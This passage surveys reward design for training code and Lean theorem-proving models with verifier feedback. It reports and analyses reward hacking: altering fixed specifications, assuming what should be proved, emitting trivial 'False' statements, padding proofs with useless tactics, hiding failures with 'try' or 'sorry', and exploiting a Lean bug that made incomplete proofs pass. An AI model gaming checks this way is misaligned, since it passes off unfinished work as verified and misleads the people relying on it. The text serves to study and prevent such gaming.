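Another solution is to stop the model that writes the program from choosing the specification. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a proposer writes Verus specifications and a solver has to meet them. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues fix the specification in advance and check that the model hasn't changed it. They trained Qwen models as agents that can run the verifier, read its errors and revise their work for up to 20 turns. In one task the agent writes the code and its proof. In another, called annotation repair, the code is already correct and the agent writes only the invariants and other hints.

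Their reward grades a failed attempt by its proof obligations. For each category $c$, such as postconditions or array bounds, let $N_c$ be the number of obligations in the task and $e_c$ the number of failures that the verifier reports. The partial score is a weighted average:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}.$$

Ma and colleagues fix $N_c$ before the attempt starts, so a model cannot raise its score by adding obligations that are easy to prove, such as the invariant `true`. AlphaVerus's formula would have allowed this.

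An audit then compares the specification with the original and searches for assumptions and other ways to skip a proof. The scores for each submission are:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies honestly | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on Dafny tasks failed the audit, depending on model size, mostly because the model had rewritten a specification it was supposed to leave unchanged. The rate fell during training, to near zero for the largest model. In one episode the specification was impossible to meet, so the model added an assumption and the verifier accepted the program. After the audit rejected the program, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The audit searches for assumptions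 using a list of forbidden constructs, so it could miss a construct that isn't on the list.

Ma and colleagues also penalized agents for not submitting, because without the penalty agents increasingly submitted nothing during the first twenty training steps. They did not reward individual turns, because doing so teaches the model to pad its episodes.

Could a model game the partial score without touching the specification? One of the paper's own examples suggests that it could. The method `Find` must return the position `i` of a value `x` in an array, or the array's length if `x` is absent. It has three postconditions:

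- `i` lies between 0 and the length of the array.
- If `i` is less than the length, the element at `i` is `x`.
- `x` does not occur before position `i`.

The program `i := a.Length;` does no searching but satisfies the first two conditions, so it scores about 0.67 if each counts as one obligation. A correct search loop without invariants scores at most about 0.33, because the solver can't prove enough about `i` after the loop ends. If honest attempts score 3 when they verify and 0 otherwise, they must verify more than 22% of the time to average a higher score than the program that does no searching.

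Ma and colleagues do not report such programs. Their largest model, with 35 billion parameters, already verified 66.1% of the Dafny coding tasks before training, so training was unlikely to push it toward settling for partial credit. The smallest started at 13.9%, below the threshold, but still improved to 27.0%. Ma and colleagues also included a partial remedy, a separately trained model that adds invariants to each submission. The agent keeps the higher of the two scores, so a correct loop without a proof can still earn full credit.

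The paper includes the comparison that CodeRL lacked. The researchers trained the 35B model again with a binary reward, keeping the other settings the same:

| Training | Annotation repair (%) | Code and proof (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Binary reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The graded reward led by 22.5 points (28 of 124 tasks) on code and proof together, but by only two of 129 tasks on annotation repair. This is strong evidence for a graded reward on the harder task, though it comes from one run per setting. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the binary reward gives 0 both for altering the specification and for failing without altering it. Ma and colleagues did not train a version without the audit, so we don't know how much the audit helped or hurt.

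Partial credit did not help models that were too weak for the task. Training with partial credit raised the 35B model's score from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair for SWE-Proof, a set of Python-based tasks drawn from real software projects. Models with up to 14B parameters, trained with the same reward, never exceeded 3.4%.

SWE-Proof also shows how much a fixed specification can leave out. In one experiment, the agent had to prove a small Python model of the required behavior and repair the project itself. In the final evaluation, 87.2% of the proofs verified, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. The verifier checks the model, not the repaired project, so a valid proof does not guarantee that the repair works.

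### Lean statements that only have to type-check

Before Lean can check a proof of an ordinary mathematical problem, someone has to translate the problem into a Lean statement. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do this with GRPO and no KL penalty. Each statement ends in `sorry` because the task does not include a proof. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the statement's syntax and types and a language model judges that it means the same as the original problem, and 0 otherwise.

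When Huang and colleagues removed the check on meaning, the model quickly learned to write the same simple statement for every problem. For a theorem in complex analysis, it wrote:

```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

`False` is a valid statement in Lean, but it has no proof. On ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems, all the model's statements passed the type check, but none matched its problem. These statements are the Lean counterpart of CompCoder's blank programs. Requiring a proof would have ruled out `False`, but the model could have written `True` instead.

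Removing Lean's check while keeping the judge led to the opposite failure. The model copied the original English into its answer, and the judge accepted 74.66% of the results, but only one of the 371 passed Lean's check. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar exploit by a model that translated statements into Lean and back into English and was rewarded for how well the meaning was preserved. The back-translation sometimes repeated the original, which earned a perfect reward however bad the Lean was.

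With both checks, the share of ProofNet problems for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced an acceptable statement on the first attempt rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. On new problems from advanced textbooks, it rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. However, the judge makes mistakes. In a separate test on ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3, the judge for most of the training, rejected about 23% of correct translations and accepted about 6% of deliberately altered ones.

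A model could learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, so Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 samples by hand. Among statements that passed the type check, people accepted 38.8%, while the smaller judge used for evaluation accepted 50.4%. For an existing translator without this training, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge was too lenient by about 12 points in both cases, so there was no sign that training had taught the model to exploit its mistakes.

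## Lean provers trained on tactic errors

Kim and Yun reward models for proving theorems, whereas FormaRL rewarded them for translating theorem statements. They grade each tactic separately, which makes their method the closest Lean counterpart to RLTF's penalty for the line that failed. They applied it to two seven-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a further-trained version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Both provers write a whole proof at once, without reasoning in English. Both are far behind today's best provers, but the experiments include enough variations to show which parts of the reward mattered.

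### A score for every tactic

Kim and Yun split each proof into its tactics and sort them by where they start in the text. Lean reports whether the whole proof passes and which tactics raise errors. If the first error occurs at tactic $j$, then tactic $k$ of proof $Y$ scores

$$\varphi(Y, T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the proof passes} \\ d_1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ d_2 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

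In the main experiments, $d_1$ is −0.05 and $d_2$ is −0.1. The kind of error makes no difference, only its position. Here is a failed attempt at the theorem `and_flip`:

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact h.left
  exact h.left
```

The first tactic, `constructor`, is correct and scores −0.05. The second gives a proof of `p` where Lean needs a proof of `q`, so it causes a type mismatch and scores −0.1. The third also scores −0.1, although it would have been the right way to prove `p`.

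Kim and Yun call this rule *first-error propagation*. They use it because the model writes from left to right, so everything after the first error continues an already broken proof. The rule also covers tactics that Lean never checks. In a plain sequence like this one, Lean stops at the first failing tactic, so the later tactics raise no errors and could be mistaken for sound steps without the rule.

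### How the score enters GRPO

The outcome $g(Y)$ is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. Kim and Yun sample four proofs of each theorem and give token $t$ of proof $i$ the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{g(Y_i) - \operatorname{mean}(g)}{\operatorname{std}(g)} + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ starts tactic } k]\,\big(\varphi(Y_i, T_k) - \operatorname{mean}(g)\big).$$

The first term is ordinary GRPO with a binary reward, applied to every token. The second term applies only to the first token of each tactic, which is usually part of the keyword, such as `intro` or `have`, that determines what kind of step follows. The baseline in both terms is the share of the four proofs that pass, so failures on easy theorems receive a larger penalty than failures on hard ones.

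The formula gives these advantages for the first token of a tactic:

| Proofs that pass | Tactic in a passing proof | Failed proof, before the error | Failed proof, from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | none | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 of 4 | +2.48 | −0.88 | −0.93 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.50 | −1.55 | −1.60 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.83 | −2.53 | −2.58 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | none | none |

The last two columns always differ by 0.05 because Kim and Yun do not divide the tactic term by the standard deviation, the step that magnifies small differences in GRPO. Once one proof passes, the outcome term far outweighs the position of the error. When all four fail, the outcome term is zero and the tactic scores are the only signal.

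### Small gains, mostly from something else

Training on 10,000 theorems took Kim and Yun less than a day on four graphics processors. They tested the provers on MiniF2F, a set of 244 school and olympiad problems, and on the 186 test problems of ProofNet. The table shows the percentage of problems that STP-Lean solved within 32 or 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
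|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Outcome only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Same penalty for every tactic (−0.1) | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Larger penalty from the error on (−0.5) | 57.0 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| No first-error propagation | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| No baseline in the tactic term | 56.7 | 57.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |

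The main gain is 2.5 points on MiniF2F with 64 attempts, or six more problems solved. Training on the outcome alone gives 1.2 of those points. On ProofNet with 64 attempts, neither method improved on the starting model. Kim and Yun report standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 1 point, but these appear to come from repeated tests of one trained model, so the variation between training runs could be larger.

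When every tactic gets the same penalty, the score doesn't depend on where the error is. The tactic term only repeats the whole-proof result, with extra weight on the keywords, and adds a flat penalty when all four proofs fail. Yet this version beat outcome-only training on MiniF2F by 2 points with 32 attempts and by 0.8 with 64. Treating the tactics before the error differently from the rest lowered the 32-attempt gain by 0.6 points and raised the 64-attempt gain by 0.5. So most of the improvement on MiniF2F did not come from using the error's location.

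The ProofNet results better support grading the penalties. The full method beat the version with equal penalties on ProofNet by about 1 point with either number of attempts. Kim and Yun conclude that separate penalties are essential for consistent results, but 1 point on ProofNet is about two problems.

The results for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 are similar. The full method beat outcome-only training by 0.4 to 1 point on all four measures. Training on tactic scores alone did about as well as the full method on MiniF2F with 64 attempts (57.8%) but scored 0.9 points lower on ProofNet. For STP-Lean, training on tactic scores alone left the MiniF2F result with 64 attempts almost unchanged, at 56.8%. This training still uses the outcome, because every tactic in a passing proof gets a score of 1.

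Kim and Yun also compared different ways of assigning the tactic score to a tactic's tokens. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, placing it on the first token gave 59.2%, spreading it over all the tokens gave 57.8%, and placing it on the last token gave 57.5%. They argue that the first token works best because it is where the model chooses its strategy.

### Would useless tactics pay?

Would a model that cannot prove a theorem get more reward if, before failing, it wrote harmless lines such as `have h2 := h`, which only repeats an assumption under a new name?

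On a theorem where every proof fails, each error-free tactic gets −0.05, so a longer proof collects more penalties rather than a positive score. But the update depends on how the scores of the model's options compare, not on whether they are positive. At any point in the proof, the tactic term gives 0 for stopping, −0.05 for writing a harmless tactic and −0.1 for trying one that fails.

Suppose the model chooses between only the last two, and picks the harmless tactic with probability $q$. The expected push towards it is proportional to

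$$q(1-q)\big(-0.05 - (-0.1)\big) = 0.05\,q(1-q),$$

which is positive. Adding the same amount to both scores would leave this push unchanged. The negative values therefore encourage the model to stop early, but they do not remove its reason to prefer a harmless tactic to a risky one.

The incentive to give up on a proof this way is weak. If a real tactic leads to a passing proof with probability $p$ and otherwise raises an error, and the other three proofs in the group fail, the tactic's first token gets $2.48p - 0.1(1-p)$ on average. This exceeds −0.05 when $p$ is above about 1.9%. The equivalent threshold for an empty program in CodeRL was 18.75%.

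Padding *before* a real attempt is a better trick because it keeps the chance of success. If the model writes `have h2 := h` before trying the same tactic, the first token of the padding gets $2.48p - 0.05(1-p)$, which is more than the real tactic would have received in its place for any value of $p$. CodeRL's `try` wrapper had the same property. But the difference is at most 0.05 per tactic, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 also keeps the model close to its original behavior.

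Padding has this advantage because each tactic's score affects only that tactic, so padding isn't penalized for the error that comes next. Kim and Yun tried the usual alternative, in which each tactic also receives credit for what follows it. They report that training became unstable and that the model reached 57.5% accuracy on MiniF2F with 64 attempts.

The method also dilutes penalties in long proofs, because the published objective averages over the tokens in each proof. A failed proof consisting of one ten-token tactic has an average tactic penalty of 0.1/10, or 0.01 per token. Adding nine harmless tactics of the same length before the error raises the total penalty to 0.55, since every tactic is penalized, but lowers the average to 0.55/100, or 0.0055 per token.

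Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and give a proof that runs out of time a score of 0 for the outcome and for every tactic. On a theorem that the model never proves, a timeout therefore carries no penalty, while an ordinary failure loses 0.05 or 0.1 per tactic. The proofs also begin with a setting that switches off Lean's own limit on computation, so a single slow tactic could cause a timeout. Kim and Yun do not report how often proofs timed out during training. They compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and found 15 the best overall. They attribute this to a short limit favouring concise proofs, although on the hardest theorems timeouts score higher than other failures.

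### What the proofs show about padding

Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable under all three kinds of training, which they take as a sign that the gains did not come from "trivial lengthening of outputs". Stable length is reasonable evidence against heavy padding, but it would not reveal a model that replaced difficult tactics with harmless ones of similar length. Kim and Yun do not count how many tactics were useless.

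The starting model, STP-Lean, could already write padding. Its published proof of a 1960 olympiad problem ends with `<;> assumption` repeated nine times. The symbol `<;>` runs a tactic on every goal that the previous tactic left, and here no goals are left, so the repetitions do nothing. Training would only have to make such padding more common. The trained model's published proof of the same problem has no such ending, but that is a single example.

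Another example, from the trained model, is closer to what the reward might encourage. The problem was to find all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model applied the equation to nine pairs of small numbers, named each result, simplified them all and then called `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because it cannot reason about an unknown function. Every earlier tactic was legal, and trying small numbers is a sensible way to explore the problem, so this isn't clearly gaming. Kim and Yun present it as a limitation of their reward, which doesn't reflect the earlier steps' lack of real progress.

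A direct check would be to delete each tactic in turn and see whether the rest of the proof behaves the same. If the share of removable tactics rose during training, and rose less with equal penalties, the reward would probably be the cause.

Researchers have seen models pad ordinary written math solutions when a learned judge scores each step. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes "step inflation", in which models broke simple operations into many small steps. In one such setup, the average step score made up 40% of the reward, so adding many easy, correct steps raised the reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that several studies found correct but unnecessary steps, while others found solutions with extremely few steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces one case of very short solutions to a baseline that penalized responses with more steps. Replacing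 the judge with Lean would prevent mistakes about whether a step is legal, but it wouldn't prevent step inflation, because the extra steps are correct.

### When a bonus cannot be padded

There is a known way to reward intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in 1999 as *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

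$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If it is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when we add up the bonuses, and the total is $\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. All attempts at a theorem start from the same state. If they also end with the same potential, they all get the same total bonus, so the best policy under the old reward is still the best under the new one.

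If the potential is minus the number of open goals, the reward for each tactic is the drop in that number. In the correct proof of `and_flip`, `constructor` adds a goal, for a reward of −1, and the two `exact` tactics close one goal each, for +1 each, so the total is 1. Padding the proof with `have h2 := h` leaves the number of goals unchanged, so it adds no reward, however often the model repeats it.

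Kim and Yun connect their scores to this theory through an ideal potential, the probability that the proof so far will lead to a valid one. This probability rises with each sound step and drops to zero at the first error. They describe their three scores as a rough version of that pattern, with passing proofs at the top, tactics before an error in the middle and the rest at the bottom.

Kim and Yun also state that the connection is conceptual and provides no guarantees, as the `and_flip` example illustrates. Its first tactic, `constructor`, scores 1 if the proof later passes and −0.05 if it later fails, even though both cases have the same state before the tactic and the same state after it. A potential that depends only on the state cannot give one step two different bonuses. Kim and Yun construct a potential that fits their scores, but they work backwards from the end of each finished proof,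 so the potential differs between proofs. The scores also don't cancel out, since they add up to 3 for the correct proof of `and_flip` and to 4 if the model adds a useless line.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) addresses the same problem in ordinary mathematics. It reports that step scores from a learned judge led models to add unnecessary steps, and proposes a mechanism called Delta that keeps the total score bounded.

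### LeanListener pays for tactics that change nothing

A second Lean system does give harmless tactics a positive score. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, introduced LeanListener, which proposes one tactic at a time. At each step of a human-written proof, the model suggests eight tactics and Lean tries them all. An invalid tactic scores 0. If a valid tactic changes the number of open goals from $G$ to $G'$, it scores

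$$R = 2\ln\!\big(1 + e^{(G - G')/2}\big).$$

The difference $G - G'$ is the shaping bonus from the example above, but the formula always converts it to a positive number, so the bonuses no longer cancel.

| Tactic in `and_flip` | Change in open goals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | none | 0 |
| `constructor` | one more | 0.95 |
| `have h2 := h` | none | 1.39 |
| `exact h.right`, after `constructor` | one fewer | 1.95 |

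At the start of the proof, the useless line scores higher than `constructor`, the correct first step. If the model proposes both along with six invalid tactics, GRPO gives the useless line an advantage of 2.12 and `constructor` 1.27. Splitting a goal is often the right move, but this reward favors a line that does nothing.

LeanListener's proofs were generally shorter than those of ReProver, the model it started from, which suggests that padding did not become common. Rajaee and colleagues do not report any. One likely reason is that training always continued from the next step of the human proof, so the model was never trained to add one harmless tactic after another. The search used to prove a theorem also tries many tactics and keeps only a sequence that works.

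The share of valid tactics among the model's top eight suggestions rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, but the share of theorems proved rose only from 52.8% to 53.2%. In another version, Rajaee and colleagues trained the model to prefer valid tactics to invalid ones, ignoring the number of goals. The best variant raised the share of valid tactics to 44.8%, but the share of theorems proved fell to between 50.3% and 50.9%. They suspect that the model learned to write longer tactics that were valid but not useful. Models trained only to write code that compiles showed the same gap between valid code and correct code.

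### Giving the model the error message

Lean's error messages can also help a model without affecting its reward. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained provers to repair their own failed proofs. They inserted each error message into the proof at the line where Lean reported it, and the model wrote a new version of the whole proof. The first training examples paired a failed proof with a correct one and an explanation of the repair written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prover then generated more examples, and Li and colleagues kept only those that ended in a proof Lean accepted, with no partial credit for failed repairs that had milder errors.

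Three error messages accounted for 52% of the errors Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B made on MiniF2F: `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, failed (22.6%), a name did not exist (16.3%), or goals remained unsolved (13.6%). On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, five messages accounted for 55% of errors.

Li and colleagues also measured how often their larger model removed each kind of error on the MiniF2F problems that its starting model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, could not solve in 64 attempts:

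| Error | Share of errors (%) | Occurrences fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals remain unsolved | 23.83 | 0.34 |
| `linarith` failed | 19.79 | 0.07 |
| `omega` failed | 10.92 | 0.12 |
| Unknown identifier | 1.93 | 1.38 |
| Type mismatch | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| Lean could not infer a required structure | 1.32 | 4.04 |
| Unknown constant | 1.24 | 1.08 |

These figures are a reason not to copy CodeRL's ranking of errors into Lean. An unknown name gets the worst grade in a compiled language, but here the larger prover fixed unknown identifiers about twenty times as often as failures of `linarith`, which occur only once the proof has reached an arithmetic step. A wrong name may need only a small correction, while a failed `linarith` can mean that a key idea is missing or that the goal is false. The ratio was only about 2.5 for the smaller prover, so a fixed ranking of errors might not suit every model.

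The gains from repair were much larger than those from tactic scores, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. With 256 attempts per problem, repair raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 41 to 110 for the 32-billion-parameter prover and from 10 to 25 for the smaller one. Training the same models on more correct proofs, without repairs, raised the totals to 44 and 16. In a smaller test on 477 problems, a model trained for two rounds solved 284 when the messages appeared at the failing lines and 246 when they all came at the end.

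Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, trained Qwen3-4B to repair failed proofs using supervised learning, without reinforcement learning. They made the training data by introducing errors into 39,492 correct proofs, for example by replacing a theorem with a similar one or swapping one tactic for another. This produced 260,125 failed proofs, each with Lean's error message and a known repair. After training, the model repaired 27.4% of the test proofs in one try, up from 1.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B repaired 26.8% under the same conditions, though it normally gets more than one attempt.

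The models repaired some faults much more often than others. The trained Qwen model fixed 39.7% of proofs with swapped tactics but only 13.2% of those in which another model had rewritten the ending. Wang and colleagues also note that a wrongly chosen theorem may cause an error much later in the proof. Kim and Yun's rule would then give the wrong choice the milder penalty and the tactics after it the larger one. A model that reads the error message, however, can still look for the cause earlier in the proof.

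### What other provers are rewarded for

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined error messages with reinforcement learning. Its seven-billion-parameter model writes a proof, receives Lean's response and revises the proof if it failed. The model is rewarded for a proof that passes and, by a smaller amount, for correct formatting. Training started from a Kimina prover of the same size and raised its MiniF2F result with 32 attempts from 63.1% to 68.4%. Reinforcement learning without the messages reached 65.5%. Much of the difference came from revision, since the trained model's first drafts alone solved 64.7%.

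Ji and colleagues dealt with all-fail groups by keeping only theorems that the model proved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts, and by leaving out of the update any group whose proofs all passed or all failed. This avoids rewarding failed proofs, but the model learns nothing from theorems it cannot yet prove. They acknowledge that strong models run short of suitable theorems.

They also tested three finer rewards, each added only when the proof passed:

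| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 68.4 |
| Plus number of tactics | 69.2 |
| Plus use of powerful tactics | 68.0 |
| Plus share of goals closed per tactic | 67.2 |

The best version solved two more problems than the plain reward, and the other two did slightly worse, so Ji and colleagues kept the plain one. None of these versions graded failed proofs, so the comparison does not test Kim and Yun's idea. Ji and colleagues explain the reward for the number of tactics by saying that fewer tactics often mean a better proof, but the published formula *adds* the number of tactics to the reward. Taken literally, it would give a full point for every useless tactic in a passing proof. The formula may have the wrong sign, and they do not report how long the resulting proofs were.

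Most open provers of this period appear to use binary rewards. Kim and Yun describe DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as trained on binary feedback from Lean. They list Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two prominent provers of 2025, among the systems that use Lean in training to check whole proofs, and add that few researchers have tried finer-grained feedback. Li and colleagues also note that existing provers often reduce Lean's output to success or failure.

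The strongest systems of 2026 in Li and colleagues' PutnamBench ranking are Aleph (668 problems solved), Seed-Prover 1.5 (581) and Hilbert (462). Li and colleagues mark the last two as using Lean's messages, but a system can read those messages and still train on a binary reward, as Leanabell-Prover-V2 does. The ranking therefore does not show whether any of the three learned from graded failures.

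## Which gaming behaviours carry over to provers

Most open provers appear to learn from a binary reward, so a failed proof earns nothing extra for having milder errors. To game such a reward, a prover has to make an invalid proof pass as a complete one, and researchers have documented several cases since 2025. Rewards that vary with the compiler errors are rarer in Lean. Neither Kim and Yun nor Rajaee and colleagues report a prover that learned to collect partial credit, but two experiments are little evidence that provers would not learn to do so.

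The table matches the tricks from code generation with their closest counterparts in Lean. A *fixed statement* means the model cannot change the theorem or the definitions it depends on. "Observed" means someone found the behaviour in a prover's output. "Predicted" means a reward could reinforce the behaviour, but nobody has reported it in a prover.

| Behaviour in code | Lean counterpart | Does a binary check on a fixed statement stop it? | Would an error-graded reward pay for it? | Status in provers |
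|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank output | A proof that consists of `skip`, which does nothing | Yes | Yes, if an open goal scores better than a failed tactic | Predicted |
| Deletion | Cutting the proof off before the failing tactic | Yes | Yes, for the same reason | Predicted |
| Stubs | `sorry` | Yes, if it covers axioms | Yes; an error count gives full marks | Observed in a hidden form |
| Caught exceptions | Wrapping the failing tactic in `try` | Yes, because the goal stays open | Yes, if the class or place of the error matters | Predicted for partial credit; observed inside forged proofs |
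| Hard-coded answers | None for a correctly stated theorem; the nearest is exploiting a misstated one | No, if the statement is wrong | Yes, but so would a binary reward | Hard-coding absent; exploitation observed |
| Overwritten tests | Changing definitions around the theorem, or triggering a fault in the checker | Yes for definitions, no for faults in Lean itself | Yes, but so would a binary reward | Observed |
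| Shifts between error classes | Trading a type mismatch for an open goal | Yes | Yes | Predicted |

Most of the tricks that a binary check stops are ones that an error-graded reward would make profitable again.

### One failed proof in four versions

Suppose a model tries to prove `and_flip` and uses the wrong half of the assumption in the last line:

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
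  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.right
```

The last line gives Lean a second proof of `q` where it needs a proof of `p`, which causes a type mismatch. Changing `right` to `left` would complete the proof. But the model could also wrap the line in `try`, delete it or replace it with `sorry`.

The table shows each version's score under three rewards. The binary reward rejects `sorry`. The error count deducts a point for each error and ignores warnings. The last column gives the score of each tactic under Kim and Yun's first-error rule, counting `try` and the tactic inside it as one tactic.

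| Last line | What Lean reports | Binary | Error count | First-error scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exact h.left` (correct) | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| `exact h.right` (honest) | Type mismatch on this line | 0 | −1 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.1 |
| `try exact h.right` | Unsolved goal `p`, for the proof as a whole | 0 | −1 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 |
| Deleted | Unsolved goal `p`, for the proof as a whole | 0 | −1 | −0.05, −0.05 |
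| `sorry` | A warning | 0 | 0 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 |

All four failed versions prove `q` but not `p`. The binary reward gives them all the same score, but the error count gives the `sorry` version the same score as the correct proof. The first-error rule penalizes the honest version most, even though the truncated and `sorry` versions don't try to prove `p`.

In Python, a `try` statement can let a program run to the end even when code inside it fails. Lean's `try` also continues when the tactic inside it fails, but the goal stays open, so Lean still rejects the proof. The error changes from a type mismatch on the last line to an unsolved goal for the proof as a whole, and the number of errors stays the same.

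The first-error scores are based on the assumption that an error about the whole proof doesn't count against any one tactic. This follows from Kim and Yun's published rule, which counts any tactic without an error of its own as sound. A program that counted the open goal as the last tactic's error would remove the advantage of `try`, but it would also penalize a correct last step in an unfinished proof.

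The error count can favour deletion too. Lean users often put each goal under its own bullet, and when one bullet fails, Lean records the error and goes on to the next:

```lean
  constructor
  · exact h.left
  · exact h.right
```

These two lines are in the wrong order, so Lean reports two type mismatches. If the model deletes both, Lean reports a single error that lists both open goals. A reward based on the number of errors would therefore increase when the model deletes two lines that it only needed to swap.

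A reward based on the class of error has a similar problem. Suppose a designer adapts CodeRL's grades to Lean, with −0.6 for a failed tactic, −0.3 for a proof whose tactics all run but leave a goal open, and +1.0 for a complete proof. The honest version of `and_flip` then scores −0.6, while the `try` version, the truncated version and a proof consisting only of `skip` all score −0.3. As in CodeRL, an honest attempt that either passes or hits a failed tactic must pass more than 18.75% of the time to earn more on average than `skip`.

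In *Compile to Compress*, Li and colleagues describe Lean's compiler as mapping many different failed proofs to a few error messages. This helps a model learn repairs that work on more than one proof, but it makes the messages a poor basis for a reward. For example, unsolved goals accounted for 11.3% of a Kimina prover's errors on PutnamBench, but the message alone doesn't show whether a proof was nearly finished or stopped early to avoid a failed tactic.

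### GRPO gives a mild failure the advantage of a success

CodeRL's grades put a wrong answer 0.3 above a crash and a correct program 1.6 above it. GRPO ignores the size of these gaps when one attempt stands out from the rest. Suppose one of $G$ attempts scores $b$ and all the others score a lower value $a$. The odd attempt lies $(b-a)(G-1)/G$ above the average, and the standard deviation is $(b-a)\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Its advantage is therefore

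$$\hat A = \frac{(b-a)(G-1)/G}{(b-a)\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The gap $b-a$ cancels, so in a group of eight, the one attempt that differs always gets $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38.

| Scores in the group | Advantage of the best attempt | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at −0.6, one at −0.3 | 2.65 | 0.26 |
| Seven at −0.6, one at +1.0 | 2.65 | 1.40 |

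Under the Lean version of CodeRL's grades, the first row could be seven attempts in which a tactic visibly fails and one that hides the same failure with `try`. GRPO would reinforce that one attempt as strongly as it reinforces the complete proof in the second row.

A success in the same group mostly corrects this, but successes are rare on hard theorems. Suppose a prover succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, hides a failed tactic in 5% of them and scores −0.6 on the rest. About 28% of its groups of eight contain exactly one hidden failure and no success, while only 0.8% contain a success. Groups that reinforce a hidden failure at full strength therefore outnumber groups that reinforce a valid proof by about 35 to 1.

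The effect weakens as more attempts in a group use the trick. Each attempt that uses it gets an advantage of 1 when half the group does, and 0 when the whole group does. By then, however, the prover has stopped making genuine attempts to prove that theorem.

Omitting the division by the standard deviation would preserve the gaps the designer chose, and Kim and Yun omit it for their tactic scores. If they had added those scores to the reward before GRPO rescaled it, the 0.05 gap between a sound tactic and a failed one could have had as much influence as a complete proof.

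### Proofs that only looked complete

The best-documented case of gaming by a prover involves a binary reward. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained provers with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The smaller prover solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not, often using `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two library facts about the sizes of sets. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had discovered.

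In May 2025, users of Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum, noticed an accepted proof that ignored most of its assumptions and did little except call `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a result that fits the goal. If `apply?` cannot finish the proof, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`, which should trigger a warning. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 could suppress this warning when the proof also mixed up universe levels, which Lean uses to keep types from containing themselves. Jason Rute pointed out on Lean Zulip that `Cardinal.toNat` could cause such a mix-up, so what looked like skill in the proof was at least partly a way to trigger the bug.

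The smaller prover's lead over the larger one on PutnamBench was a warning sign. When writing proofs without reasoning first, the smaller prover solved 23 problems in 1,024 attempts and the larger one solved 16. On ProofNet, with the same settings, the larger prover solved 31.2% of the problems and the smaller one solved 24.7%.

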